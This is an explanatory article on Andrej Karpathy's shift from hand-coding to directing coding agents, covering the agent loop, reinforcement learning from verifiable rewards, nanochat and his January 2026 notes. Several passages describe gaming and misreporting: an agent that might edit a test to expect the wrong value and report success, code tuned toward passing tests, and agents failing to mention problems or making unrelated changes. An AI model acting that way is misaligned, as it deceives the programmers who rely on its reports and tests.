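# Andrej Karpathy's January 2026 claim that coding agents write 80% of his code

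## Coding agents, and who Andrej Karpathy is

On 26 January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote on the social network X that his programming had gone from about 80% manual work and 20% coding agents in November 2025 to roughly the reverse in December. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming.

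A coding agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads files, edits code, runs commands and acts on the results until it marks the task as done. Karpathy mentioned two, Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI.

### The agent loop

A large language model continues text. In *How coding agents work*, Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly complete with "mat". A model can likewise complete a Python function from its opening line. It works on tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words. It retains nothing between calls, so a chat program has to resend the whole conversation each time the user adds a line.

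A model's output is also only text. To let it do anything else, programmers wrap it in software that can run functions, called tools, on request. The system prompt, a set of hidden instructions at the start of the conversation, lists the tools and the format for requesting one. When the model's reply contains a request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, the most powerful of which can run any command in the computer's terminal.

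Suppose a small web shop gives 10% off every order of 100 euros or more. Its software has automated tests, which are short programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. One test places an order of exactly 100 euros and checks that the price is 90, but the price comes out as 100. The programmer types that the discount test is failing and asks the agent to fix it.

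1. The software sends the model this request along with the system prompt. The model replies with a request to run the tests.
2. The software runs them and adds the output to the conversation: one failure, expected 90, got 100, with the name of the file.
3. The model asks to read that file. It contains the condition `total > 100`.
4. The model asks for an edit that turns `>` into `>=`, and the software changes the file on disk.
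5. The model asks to run the tests again. They all pass.
6. The model writes a sentence about what it changed and requests no further tool, so the loop ends and the programmer gets control back.

The programmer typed one sentence, and the software called the model five times. Each call included everything that came before it, which is why long tasks become expensive. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so agents leave the earlier conversation unchanged to get the discount.

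In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison summarizes this in a short definition: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He regards running code as the most important ability, because a model that cannot run what it writes cannot check whether it works. Running the test before the edit also mattered, because the initial failure makes the later pass evidence that the edit did something.

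But a passing test shows only that the code does what the test checks. Suppose the shop's owner had wanted the discount only for orders above 100 euros, and the test was wrong. The agent would have gone through the same six steps, "fixed" correct code, and stopped. It could also have changed the test to expect 100 and reported success. Either way, every test would pass, and only someone who knew what the shop wanted could tell that something was wrong.

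### Chat, autocomplete and the harness

A chat assistant can find the same bug, but the programmer has to paste the function into a window, copy the suggested correction into the file, run the test and, if it fails again, paste the new error back. Autocomplete does even less. A model suggests the next few words or lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects them.

Most AI coding products still offered completion or chat in 2024, when Boris Cherny, who later created Claude Code, joined Anthropic, according to 虎嗅网's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a talk he gave. Models could already write whole functions and files, but the products seldom let them read a codebase, change files or use the terminal. Cherny experimented with removing most of those restrictions. So some of the progress since then came from giving models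 this access and some from better models, and it is hard to say how much came from each.

The 80% of his coding that Karpathy described as manual in November included autocomplete, so a model was already supplying some of that code. The change he described was therefore from typing with AI suggestions to telling agents what to write.

Programmers call the software around the model the harness. It contains the system prompt (which can be hundreds of lines long), the tools, the rules about which commands may run without a person's approval, and the code that selects which parts of a large project the model is given. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and the models inside them change every few months. Willison says that a basic harness, which is a simple tool loop, takes a few dozen lines of code, but that a good one takes much more work.

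How much the harness contributes changes over time. 虎嗅网 reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had deleted more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for the model Opus 5, after trials in which the model did better without the instructions. Cherny advises developers to delete their own custom instructions every six months and to restore one only where the model keeps failing without it. There is also a case for adding instructions. A model does not learn from its mistakes between tasks, but Willison points out that an agent can still improve if its user writes the lessons into its instructions or tools. Developers can follow both pieces of advice by adding instructions after repeated failures and deleting them when a new model arrives, but this means that two people using the same agent may have quite different instructions and tools.

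### Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

A model in the loop could still ask for the wrong file or try the same failing edit ten times. Much of a model's skill at using the loop comes from a kind of training that became standard only in 2025.

Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) lists three stages that laboratories had been using to train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Laboratories then added reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces human preference.

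In rough outline, the trainer gives the model a task *x*, such as a program with a failing test, and has it make many attempts. A check gives each attempt *y* a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), which is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward, which is the share of attempts that pass, since every reward is 0 or 1. If the model makes sixteen attempts at the discount bug and four succeed, the adjustment makes the choices in those four more likely and the choices in the other twelve less likely. If the successful attempts tended to read the file before editing it and to rerun the test afterwards, those habits grow stronger, although nobody wrote them down or demonstrated them.

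Karpathy wrote that models trained in this way develop "strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They split a problem into intermediate steps and go back and forth until something works. Earlier training stages had trouble producing these strategies because, as Karpathy explained in a passage reproduced on the blog hsu.cy (2025), it is unclear what the best line of reasoning, or the best recovery from an error, looks like for a language model. A human teacher can show how a human would solve the problem, but that approach may not suit the model, so the model has to find out for itself what works. In use, the model works through these steps in text before it answers. This is particularly helpful in debugging, where the model has to trace an error back through several functions to its source.

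The method is slightly older than the date Karpathy gives. Willison (2025), in his review of the year, traces it to OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024, while Karpathy was describing when it became a regular stage of training.

Code suits this training unusually well because a computer can check it as often as a trainer likes, without human judgment. A compiler rejects a malformed program within seconds, and a test suite gives a plain pass or fail. By contrast, experts may disagree about an essay or a legal strategy, and the results of a business plan take years. Training on code also closely resembles the later work, since in both cases the model edits a program and receives the test results.

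The same property helps when the agent is at work. In *58 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”*, Willison describes how Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird web browser project, used Claude Code and Codex to translate the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ into Rust. Kling required the new version's output to match the old one's byte for byte. He chose what to translate and in which order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The translation came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, while Kling would have expected it to take months by hand. Comparing new code against a working program is about as strong a check as software gets, and most projects don't have such a program to compare against.

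The training has a predictable bias where the check is weaker. A test suite rewards a clean solution and a clumsy one equally, as long as both pass. In February 2026 Chris Lattner, the creator of the Swift programming language and the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed a C compiler that a team of Claude agents had written. In remarks quoted by Willison, Lattner was impressed overall and likened the compiler to early work by a strong undergraduate team, but several of its design choices suggested to him "optimization toward passing tests" where a human would have built general abstractions. One expert's reading of one program does not prove that the training caused this flaw, but the flaw is what one would expect from the training, and it resembles some of the complaints in Karpathy's notes.

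### Karpathy's career, and his interest in the matter

Karpathy was born in Bratislava in 1986 and moved to Toronto at fifteen. He earned a doctorate at Stanford under the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, where he designed and taught the university's first deep learning course, which grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017. On his website he calls himself a "founding member" of OpenAI, where he was a research scientist from 2015 to 2017. He then spent five years as director of AI at Tesla, leading the team that built the computer vision for Autopilot, its driver assistance system. He returned to OpenAI in 2023, left in February 2024, and founded Eureka Labs, an AI education company, that July. Many programmers know him mainly as a teacher, through his videos and his small, readable programs that build a neural network or a language model from scratch. His notes drew attention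 partly because someone who likes to program this way is not an obvious candidate to give up writing code by hand.

In February 2025, Karpathy coined one of the best-known terms in AI coding when he posted about a "new kind of coding" that he called vibe coding, in which a person describes what they want and accepts the code the model writes without studying it. Roytburg (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*, notes that the model Karpathy cited in that post was Anthropic's and that Collins Dictionary later made the phrase its word of the year. Claude Code came out three weeks after the post.

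The term's meaning loosened as it became famous, and some people now use it for any code that a model has written. Willison thinks this is a mistake and keeps to the original sense, in which the programmer can "forget that the code even exists". The narrow sense is more useful here because the January notes describe something else. The Decoder reported that Karpathy advised anyone with code they care about to watch the agents "like a hawk". The usual name for directing agents while remaining responsible for the result is agentic engineering.

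On 19 May 2026 Karpathy announced that he had joined Anthropic. He works on pretraining, and Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* reported that he would help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. In July he cut his X profile to a single line, and rumours spread that he had resigned. 杨 (2026) reported in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职* that he denied them.

Karpathy made the claim in January, before the move, when he worked for neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. He had left OpenAI nearly two years earlier, and he credited both companies' agents. He may have been wrong about his own habits, as people often are, but he was not promoting an employer's product. The same is true of what he wrote about agents in February and March.

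Since May, Karpathy has made his statements as an employee of Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, he wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap", in a post preserved in Willison's *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*. Later that month Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which puts Claude into the workplace chat program Slack, and Karpathy described it as the third major redesign of how people interact with language models. Some of his long-time followers thought he was exaggerating, and 量子位's *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职* records the jibe that the educator had become a "company man".

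The jibe is not evidence against what he said about either product. He probably knows more about Claude now than he did in January, because he works with its makers, but he also has more reason to praise it. His reports of how he works are first-hand evidence, whatever their date, but his praise since May of Anthropic's products needs support from people Anthropic does not pay.

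## October 2025: why Karpathy wrote nanochat mostly by hand

Three months before the January notes, Karpathy had tried coding agents on his own project, nanochat, and given up on them. Released on 13 October 2025, nanochat is an open repository containing everything needed to build a small imitation of ChatGPT. According to Willison's *nanochat* (2025), it has about 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python using PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, with a little Rust. For about $100, anyone can train a model that can more or less hold a conversation by running the program for four hours on a rented machine with eight GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic of training), at about $24 an hour.

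In a follow-up post, which Gizmodo quotes, Karpathy wrote that the code was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)". He had tried Claude and Codex agents "a few times" and found them "net unhelpful". Futurism also quotes his guess that this was because the repository was "too far off the data distribution", meaning that it differed too much from the code the models were trained on. Later that week he explained himself at length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

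Goldman (2025) reported in *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?* that Karpathy made nanochat for his education company, and Karpathy told Patel that it would be the final project of a course. He had already published small programs for the individual steps of building a chatbot. Over a bit more than a month, he built the whole sequence and made the code clean enough to learn from. He suggested that students keep his code on one monitor and rebuild it on the other without copying and pasting, because building something exposes gaps in knowledge that a reader doesn't notice. "If I can't build it, I don't understand it", he said, crediting the physicist Richard Feynman. Working code from an agent would therefore not have served his purpose if students couldn't follow it.

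### Three ways of working

Karpathy told Patel that programmers fell into three groups. Some rejected language models and typed everything themselves, which he thought was probably a mistake by then. Others, including him, still wrote a lot from scratch but let autocomplete finish what they started, correcting it when it was wrong. That left the programmer "very much the architect". The rest typed a request and let an agent carry it out. He called this vibe coding, using his own term in its looser sense.

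He had worked this way for some time. *How Andrej Karpathy's LLM Workflow is Redefining Developer Productivity* (Madan, 2025) summarizes an August post in which he estimated that autocomplete made up about 75% of his AI assistance. That figure is a share of the help he got from models and can't be converted into a share of his code. For larger pieces, he ran Claude Code or Codex alongside his editor, ready to press Escape when they went off track. When none of these tools could fix a bug, he took it to GPT-5 Pro, a slower and stronger OpenAI model.

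He was even more cautious with code that he "actually and professionally" cared about, according to a spring post reproduced in *Coding with LLMs* (2025). He gave the model all the relevant files, described one small change, and asked for several approaches with pros and cons before letting it write any code. He had been keeping vibe coding away from code he cared about since at least that spring, so Futurism was wrong to suggest that he had fallen out of love with it.

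### Eight GPUs and one missing container

Patel asked for an example of what the agents got wrong, and Karpathy chose the way nanochat coordinates its GPUs.

To train a model, a program shows it a batch of text and calculates the gradient, a list of numbers giving, for every parameter in the model, how the error would change if that parameter went up slightly. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With eight GPUs, each one holds a copy of the model and works on a different eighth of the batch, so each arrives at a different gradient. The copies have to stay identical, so the GPUs exchange their gradients and all use the average. In the simplest form of training:

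*g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₈) / 8

new parameters = old parameters − *η* × *g*

Here *η* is the size of the step. PyTorch has a standard tool for the exchange, Distributed Data Parallel. The programmer wraps the model in it, and it automatically starts sending gradients between the GPUs while they are still calculating. Karpathy didn't need it and instead wrote his own routine inside the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the parameters.

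The models kept trying to get him to use the container. "They couldn't get past that", he told Patel.

Both designs can produce the same average and so train the same model. The standard container was wrong here because Karpathy had decided against it, but a test that checked only the result would pass with either design. An agent that judged its work by such a test would have no reason to keep his routine.

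Karpathy thought the models were relying too much on their memory of how people usually write such code. More generally, he suspected that the knowledge models absorb from the internet holds them back, and he hoped researchers would find a way to remove most of it and keep the problem-solving ability, which he called the "cognitive core". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had also seen models repeat the same unwanted change, but he explained it differently in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thought models are right to expect the standard version of this container, since almost nobody writes their own, but that they should stop expecting it when told otherwise.

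I would expect these two diagnoses to have different cures, so the disagreement is worth keeping in view.

Karpathy's example could mean that the models' knowledge itself hinders them, in which case agents would need a different kind of model before they could work on code like nanochat. It could also mean that the models only respond too weakly to correction, and better training of the existing kind might then be enough.

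Patel pointed out that the techniques in nanochat were already in published papers, and perhaps in other repositories. Karpathy replied that the models had learned the techniques but could not fit them into his code, which had its own style and assumptions. The whole program was about 83,000 tokens, small enough to show to a model. When he had twenty minutes to spare, Karpathy pasted all of it into GPT-5 Pro and asked questions, often with good results, even while he was rejecting the edits that agents made to it.

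### What he would have had to clean up

His other complaints were about style, mainly that the models wrote defensive code. They kept adding try-catch statements, which specify what a program does if an operation fails. If a data file is missing, a plain script stops with an error, while a defensive one might print a warning and carry on without the data. That can be sensible in a service with thousands of users, but in a teaching program it adds lines to read and may hide the mistake.

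Karpathy said the models were trying to turn nanochat into "a production code base" with precautions that his assumptions let him leave out. They misread those assumptions and wrote code for situations he had already ruled out, which made the program longer and more complicated. The August post has similar complaints, including that models copied code where a shared function would do and used nested conditions where one line was enough.

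The models also used deprecated functions, which are still in a library but which its maintainers advise against using. This probably has the same cause as the trouble with the container, since years of public code contain many more examples of an old function than of its recent replacement.

Karpathy said he could have fixed all this. He called the agents "not net useful", meaning that describing the work, reading the code and repairing it would take him at least as much time as the agents saved in typing. He already knew how to build every part of nanochat, so they could save him little. Most programmers have less exacting standards and more ordinary projects, as Mowshowitz also suspected. A few attempts by one expert on an unusual repository are good evidence that agents had these faults in October 2025, but they reveal little about how useful agents were to everyone else.

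### Typing a few letters or writing a request

Karpathy also found it annoying to explain what he wanted in English. It was quicker to go to where the code belonged and type its first few letters, and autocomplete usually supplied the rest. He called this a way of specifying code with "very high information bandwidth".

Suppose the web shop's programmer wants to round prices to the nearest cent after the discount. An agent needs a request such as "in the function that calculates the order total, round the result to two decimal places after applying the discount". With autocomplete, the programmer clicks below the discount, types `total = ro`, and the model offers `round(total, 2)`. The University of Delaware's *Autocomplete*, part of a guide to coding with AI, says "The act of typing is the prompt." In this example, the cursor's position supplies the file, the function and the point in the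 calculation, and the surrounding code supplies the variable's name.

The argument is strongest when the programmer already knows what the line should look like. It gets weaker as the job grows, because a programmer may be able to ask for three hundred lines in one English sentence, which is much faster than typing them. It also fails when the programmer doesn't know the programming language well enough to type the first few letters, as happened to Karpathy himself.

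### The report and the tokenizer

He did use the models for some of nanochat, such as the code that generates a report, which he partly vibe-coded. That code was mostly boilerplate, meaning routine code that programmers write repeatedly in much the same form, and nothing important depended on it.

The other was the tokenizer, the component that turns text into tokens. Karpathy wanted a faster version in Rust, a language he was fairly new to but one with plenty of public code for models to learn from. He fully understood his existing Python version and had tests to go with it, so he felt safe letting a model write some of the Rust. Andreas Kling had a similar safeguard when agents translated Ladybird's JavaScript engine.

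The tokenizer was a technically demanding part of the project that agents could help with. Unlike with the gradient routine, Karpathy had a working version to compare the new code with, and he cared less about how that code was arranged.

### "They just don't work"

Near the start of the interview, Karpathy told Patel to think of an agent as an employee or intern, and asked when he would prefer to give his staff's work to Claude or Codex. Patel didn't do so, Karpathy said, "because they just don't work". This is the best-known line of the interview, but it has little to do with nanochat. Less than a minute before saying this, Karpathy had called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said that he used Claude and Codex daily. The two views are consistent, since people use many tools every day that could not replace a colleague.

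Some coverage blurred the difference between Karpathy finding coding agents useful and thinking they could match a human worker. The title *OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy says it will take a decade before AI agents actually work* (2025) makes the tools sound useless until 2035. Fortune (2025) presented his remarks as comfort for employees worried about their jobs, though it mentioned that he used the tools. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away* reported both points clearly: he saw practical benefits in Codex and Claude Code but thought they were nowhere near a human intern.

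Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents a day before he heard the interview. In Willison (2025), *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he concluded that Karpathy defined agents differently. Willison agreed that agents able to replace a person and learn on the job were not arriving in 2025, but argued that coding agents running tools in a loop were "here already".

The podcast host Rob Wiblin later said that Karpathy had called agents "slop" and "completely reversed his view" two months afterwards. Karpathy did use the word, while complaining that the industry was pretending the models' work was amazing, but he added moments later that the models *were* amazing and needed a lot more work. He reversed his judgement that agents were not worth using for most of his own code, which is compatible with still thinking that no agent is ready to be an employee.

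### Why a decade

Karpathy's "decade of agents" was a reply to people who had called 2025 the year of agents. Mowshowitz attributes that slogan to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, among others. Roytburg (2025) attributes it to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* Karpathy expected agents to improve throughout the decade and people to hand over work to them gradually, much as programmers had handed over the writing of assembly code to compilers.

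Karpathy said agents could not work as employees because they were not intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, and could not operate a computer as a person does. They also lacked continual learning, the ability to retain what they learn on the job. A model starts every session from the same point, whereas people, he suggested, turn some of the day's experience into lasting knowledge while they sleep. He compared Claude Code and Codex to primary-school pupils with perfect memories who could pass doctoral-level quizzes without really knowing what they were doing.

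His years at Tesla made him more cautious. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck on the road in 1986, and around 2014 he took a faultless ride in a car from Google's project, now Waymo. In 2025 he still did not consider self-driving solved. He called the work in between a "march of nines". The first nine means succeeding 90% of the time, the second 99% and the third 99.9%, and each takes about the same amount of work. By that count, a demonstration that works 90% of the time has taken about a fifth of the work needed to reach 99.999%.

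Each extra nine of reliability matters more on long tasks. If an agent has to get twenty steps right in a row and each succeeds independently 90% of the time, it finishes about 12% of its tasks. At 99% per step it finishes 82%, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so this calculation underestimates their success rate, but it shows why a system can give an impressive demonstration and still be too unreliable to run unsupervised. Karpathy thought production software needed this kind of reliability because one mistake could expose the personal data of millions of people, though he exempted vibe coding, where little is at stake.

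Patel objected that self-driving developers had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. He added that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy granted that software spreads more easily than anything physical, but he was less sure that the models had common sense, because they still made too many mistakes.

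Karpathy said his ten-year estimate drew on about fifteen years of watching predictions in the field, and that when he averaged it out "it just feels like a decade to me". Mowshowitz thought ten years was far too long for useful agents, though less so if Karpathy meant AI that could do any job. He also objected that Karpathy was projecting the pace of the past decade onto a field that was speeding up. Roytburg reported that in a long post after the interview, Karpathy called ten years "a very bullish timeline" for artificial general intelligence. In the same post, Karpathy said his forecasts were five to ten times longer than those at a San Francisco AI party.

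His experience with nanochat did influence the forecast. Patel observed that many predictions of explosive progress assume that AI will soon automate AI research, while Karpathy had found agents weakest at that sort of programming. Karpathy agreed that this was one reason his timelines were longer, since the models were "not very good at code that has never been written before". He had cause to reconsider that reason sooner than the others, because within months he had built a system in which a coding agent ran hundreds of experiments to find better ways of training nanochat, as Willison describes. A better coding agent would not necessarily remove the separate obstacles of the march of nines and the lack of continual learning.

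## January 2026: what Karpathy's notes say

On 26 December 2025, a month before the notes, Karpathy wrote on X that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". The post had 16 million views by early January, when *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape* (2026) reproduced it with some of the replies.

Karpathy wrote that programmers were contributing less and less of the code themselves. He felt he could be "10X more powerful" if he properly combined the tools that had come out over the past year, and he blamed his failure to do so on his own lack of skill. Programmers had a lot to learn, including subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of a job), hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments), permissions and plugins. They also needed a feel for where the models succeed and fail, which is hard to develop when the same request may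 get a different answer tomorrow and a new model comes out every few months. Karpathy compared the situation to receiving a powerful alien tool without a manual.

Business Today's *Never felt this behind* (2025) reported that Karpathy believes AI can make developers ten times more powerful. The factor of ten was his impression of what he was missing, and he did not say he had gained anything close to it.

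Boris Cherny replied that he felt the same way most weeks. He had recently started looking for a memory leak in Claude Code by hand, and he often had to remind himself that Claude could probably do such jobs. Karpathy answered that the tool shoots pellets and sometimes misfires, but "once in a while when you hold it just right" a laser beam comes out and melts the problem. He still found the tool erratic, though by his later account agents were already doing most of his coding that month.

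### The two ratios

Karpathy's January post begins "A few random notes from claude coding quite a bit last few weeks" (Agentpedia, *Karpathy Claude Code skills guide*). It therefore draws mainly on his use of Claude, although he mentions Codex near the end. Readers quoted and debated long passages of the post in a thread with 847 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News (bigwheels, *A few random notes from Claude coding quite a bit last few weeks*, 2026).

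Karpathy described his November work as about "80% manual+autocomplete coding and 20% agents". By December, he wrote, it had become "80% agent coding and 20% edits+touchups". The two ratios divide the work differently, although The Decoder called the second the exact opposite of the first. In November, he wrote most of his code with autocomplete and agents wrote the rest, whereas the 20% in December consisted of corrections, mostly to code that an agent had already written. Karpathy did not say whether that 20% was the share of an agent's lines he rewrote or the share of his day he spent on corrections.

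He was now "mostly programming in English", a bit sheepishly, and it hurt his ego. He accepted that because the power to change software in large "code actions" was "just too net useful", as quoted in ShiftMag's *Andrej Karpathy Admits Software Development Has Changed for Good*. This reversed his view from October, when he had called agents "not net useful", meaning that they did not save more work than they caused.

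Karpathy guessed that the same switch to agents was happening to "well into double digit percent of engineers", while the share of the public that knew about it was in the low single digits. He cited no survey for either figure. He also didn't name a project, and a Hacker News commenter, hollowturtle, asked what he was building. The question is reasonable because agents do better on some code than on other code, as Karpathy had found with nanochat. *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* adds that the ratio may apply more to new or personal projects than to old software that a company has to maintain.

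### A few sessions beside an editor

Karpathy worked with a few small Claude Code sessions on the left of his screen and an IDE on the right, which he used to read the agents' code and make his own edits. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is an editor with built-in tools for searching, running and debugging code.

This was a fairly cautious arrangement for the time. Some programmers were saying that nobody needed an IDE any more, and others were promoting swarms, in which many agents work on a project at once. Karpathy thought the enthusiasm for both ideas was "too much for right now". Code with Andrea (2026) describes Gas Town, the programmer Steve Yegge's system for coordinating 20 to 30 Claude Code agents. Cherny ran five sessions on his own machine and another five to ten on Anthropic's website.

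Karpathy's advice to watch agents "like a hawk" was for code that people care about. He wrote that the agents now made subtle conceptual errors rather than simple syntax errors, and he listed wrong assumptions, failure to mention problems, bloated code and unrelated changes. A compiler catches syntax errors, but a program built on a wrong assumption may still run, so a person has to read the code. That also limits how many agents one person can use, because if Karpathy has to read everything that matters, running thirty agents will mostly add to the code waiting for his review.

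Karpathy had made a few simple attempts to prevent these faults with instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code reads when it starts, but the faults continued. Plan mode, in which the agent sets out its approach before changing any files, helped somewhat, but he wanted a lighter version that would fit into an ordinary session.

### Enjoyment, and a split among programmers

Karpathy found programming more fun with agents, which he had not expected, because they took over the "fill in the blanks drudgery" and left him the creative part. He got stuck less often and felt braver about what he attempted, because there was almost always some way to make progress. He felt much faster, but thought the main effect was that he did more, including things he would not have tried before. But he also noticed that he was slowly losing the ability to write code by hand, and he expected 2026 to bring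 a "slopacolypse" of low-quality AI output.

Karpathy knew that other programmers found working with agents less fun. He suggested that agents would split engineers into those who "primarily liked coding" and those who "primarily liked building". The first group would lose the part of the job they enjoyed, while the second would get their programs sooner.

Karpathy doesn't clearly belong to either group. He had written nanochat mostly by hand the previous autumn, partly because he thinks people understand a program only when they can build it, but by January he was enjoying not having to type. A person's preference may depend on whether they want to have the program or to learn from writing it.

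He ended with several questions. He asked whether programming with agents would come to feel like playing StarCraft, playing Factorio (a game about building automated factories) or playing music. He also asked whether generalists would increasingly outperform specialists, since models were better at filling in details than at grand strategy. Another question was what would happen to the "10X engineer", by which he meant the gap between the best engineer and the average one. He thought this gap might well grow a lot.

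A commenter in the thread objected that the original measure compared the best programmer with the worst, not with the average. Agents could raise one ratio while lowering the other. Suppose five programmers produce 1, 3, 3, 3 and 10 units of work without agents, and 5, 5, 5, 5 and 40 with them. The best programmer goes from 2.5 times the average to 3.3 times, but from 10 times the worst to 8 times. *Claude Code #4* predicts something like this, with weak programmers becoming reasonably capable and the strongest pulling further ahead by supervising many agents.

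### Why stamina helps

Karpathy wrote that agents keep trying things when a person would get tired or discouraged and leave a hard problem for another day. Watching one struggle for a long time and succeed half an hour later was a "feel the AGI" moment for him, and it made him think that stamina is a "core bottleneck to work".

"It's a computer program running in the cloud", hollowturtle replied, and asked what else he had expected. Persistence alone is indeed unremarkable, since any loop runs until something stops it, and an agent could spend thirty minutes retrying the same failing edit. But to succeed, it has to use the errors from its earlier attempts, one of the habits that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards strengthens.

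Retrying also weakens one of Karpathy's October arguments. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes only about 12% of twenty-step tasks if it can never correct itself. Suppose it notices every failure and gets a second try, which again works 90% of the time. It then fails a step only when both tries fail:

chance of getting a step right = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99

chance of finishing twenty steps = 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

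The second try often fails for the same reason as the first, so the real gain is smaller. The agent also has to detect that it failed, which requires something to check its work against.

### Success criteria instead of instructions

Karpathy's main advice was to give the agent a way to check its work. "Don't tell it what to do, give it success criteria and watch it go", he wrote. He suggested having the agent write tests first and then code that passes them. For a website, he would connect the agent to a browser so that it can open the page and see whether it works. He also recommended starting with a naive algorithm, slow but very likely correct, and then asking the agent to make it faster while "preserving correctness". He described this as moving from an imperative style, which lists the steps, to a declarative one, which describes the result.

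An example in Guo (2026), *Karpathy's Claude Code Field Notes*, follows only half of this advice. It contrasts step-by-step instructions for reading a file of users with a request for the names of everyone over 30 who lives in Beijing. The request is declarative, but it gives the agent no way to check whether its list is right or whether it should try again.

Karpathy published no tool with his notes, according to Agentpedia, but other people soon wrote instruction files for agents and named them after him. *Andrej Karpathy Guidelines* (2026) does include the check. It changes "Fix the bug" to "Write a test that reproduces it, then make it pass", and when the request is to reorganize code, it requires the tests to pass before and after.

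The naive algorithm is the most instructive of his suggestions. Suppose the owner of the web shop has a list of daily profits and losses and wants the most profitable run of consecutive days. If the results are 3, −5, 4, 2, −1 and 6 euros, the best run is from the third day to the sixth, with a total of 11 euros.

1. The programmer asks the agent for a routine that adds up every possible run and returns the largest total. A list of *n* days contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 runs, so six days contain 21. The routine takes only a few lines, and the programmer can see by reading it that it leaves nothing out.
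2. Ten years of results contain more than 6.6 million runs, and adding them all up separately means handling about 8 billion numbers. The programmer asks for a second routine that goes through the list only once. It must give the same answer as the first on 10,000 random lists, and the agent may not change the first routine.
3. The agent's second routine calculates, for each day, the best total of any run that ends on that day:

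   best run ending today = today's result + max(best run ending yesterday, 0)

The first day's value is its own result. For the six days above, the values are 3, −2, 4, 6, 5 and 11, so the answer is 11.
4. Suppose the agent makes a common mistake and starts its record of the largest value at 0. The six-day list still gives 11. But one of the random lists is −3, −2, for which the slow routine returns −2 and the fast one returns 0.
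5. The agent sees the mismatch, starts the record at the first day's result instead, and runs the comparison again. It stops when the routines agree on all 10,000 lists.

The programmer never had to think of a period in which the shop only lost money, but the random lists do have to include short ones. If profits and losses are equally likely, a thirty-day list contains only losses about once in a billion times, so 10,000 such lists would almost certainly miss the mistake. If the lists are one to eight days long, with each length equally likely, about one in eight reveals it.

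Programmers knew this method long before they had agents. *Importance of naive solutions* (2022) recommends leaving the slow version out of the finished product but using it as a reference, and testing that the fast version is faster. Karpathy had done something similar in October, when he let a model help write nanochat's tokenizer in Rust and tested it against his Python version. He fully understood that Python version, but in January he suggested that the agent write the reference.

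The programmer still has to read the slow routine carefully, because the comparison shows only that the two routines agree. If the owner wants 0 when no run made a profit, the slow routine is wrong, and the fast one will have to be wrong too to pass the test. The method also does nothing about clumsy code unless the programmer adds a check for it. Some goals are hard to turn into checks. A commenter on Hacker News thought it close to impossible to write success criteria for a game in advance, because so much depends on how it looks and feels to play.

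### "Phase shift", not "phase change"

Near the end of the post, Karpathy wrote that the capabilities of agents, "Claude & Codex especially", had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025". He wrote that this had "caused a phase shift in software engineering and closely related". The phrase is missing its last word, and *LLM Coding Notes* reproduces it that way. The Decoder and ShiftMag both changed "phase shift" to "phase change".

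By "phase shift", Karpathy probably meant a phase change, such as water freezing, although in physics the term refers to the displacement of a wave. *Karpathy on Claude Code* uses freezing to explain his remark. The temperature falls gradually, but the water turns to ice at a particular point. On that reading, models could have been improving steadily for months before they became good enough for him to change how he worked.

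Karpathy thought the models' intelligence was now well ahead of everything around it, including the tools that connect the models to other software and the way companies organize their work. He expected 2026 to be a "high energy year" as the industry absorbed what agents could do.

### What became of his October claims

Karpathy did not go back over the October interview in the notes, so what he withdrew has to come from comparing the two.

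He clearly withdrew his judgement that agents were not worth using for most of his own code. In October he had called autocomplete his "sweet spot" (*Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* reproduces the passage) and used agents only for some kinds of code. In January he called agents a "net huge improvement" and found it very difficult to imagine going back. He also gave up his objection to writing requests in English, at least for large changes. He still made small edits by hand, the kind for which he had said that typing the code himself was quicker.

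He still had most of his earlier complaints about the code itself. Agents still misunderstood what he wanted and made programs longer than necessary. He did not repeat his complaints about defensive try-catch statements and deprecated functions, but he did not say that agents had stopped using them.

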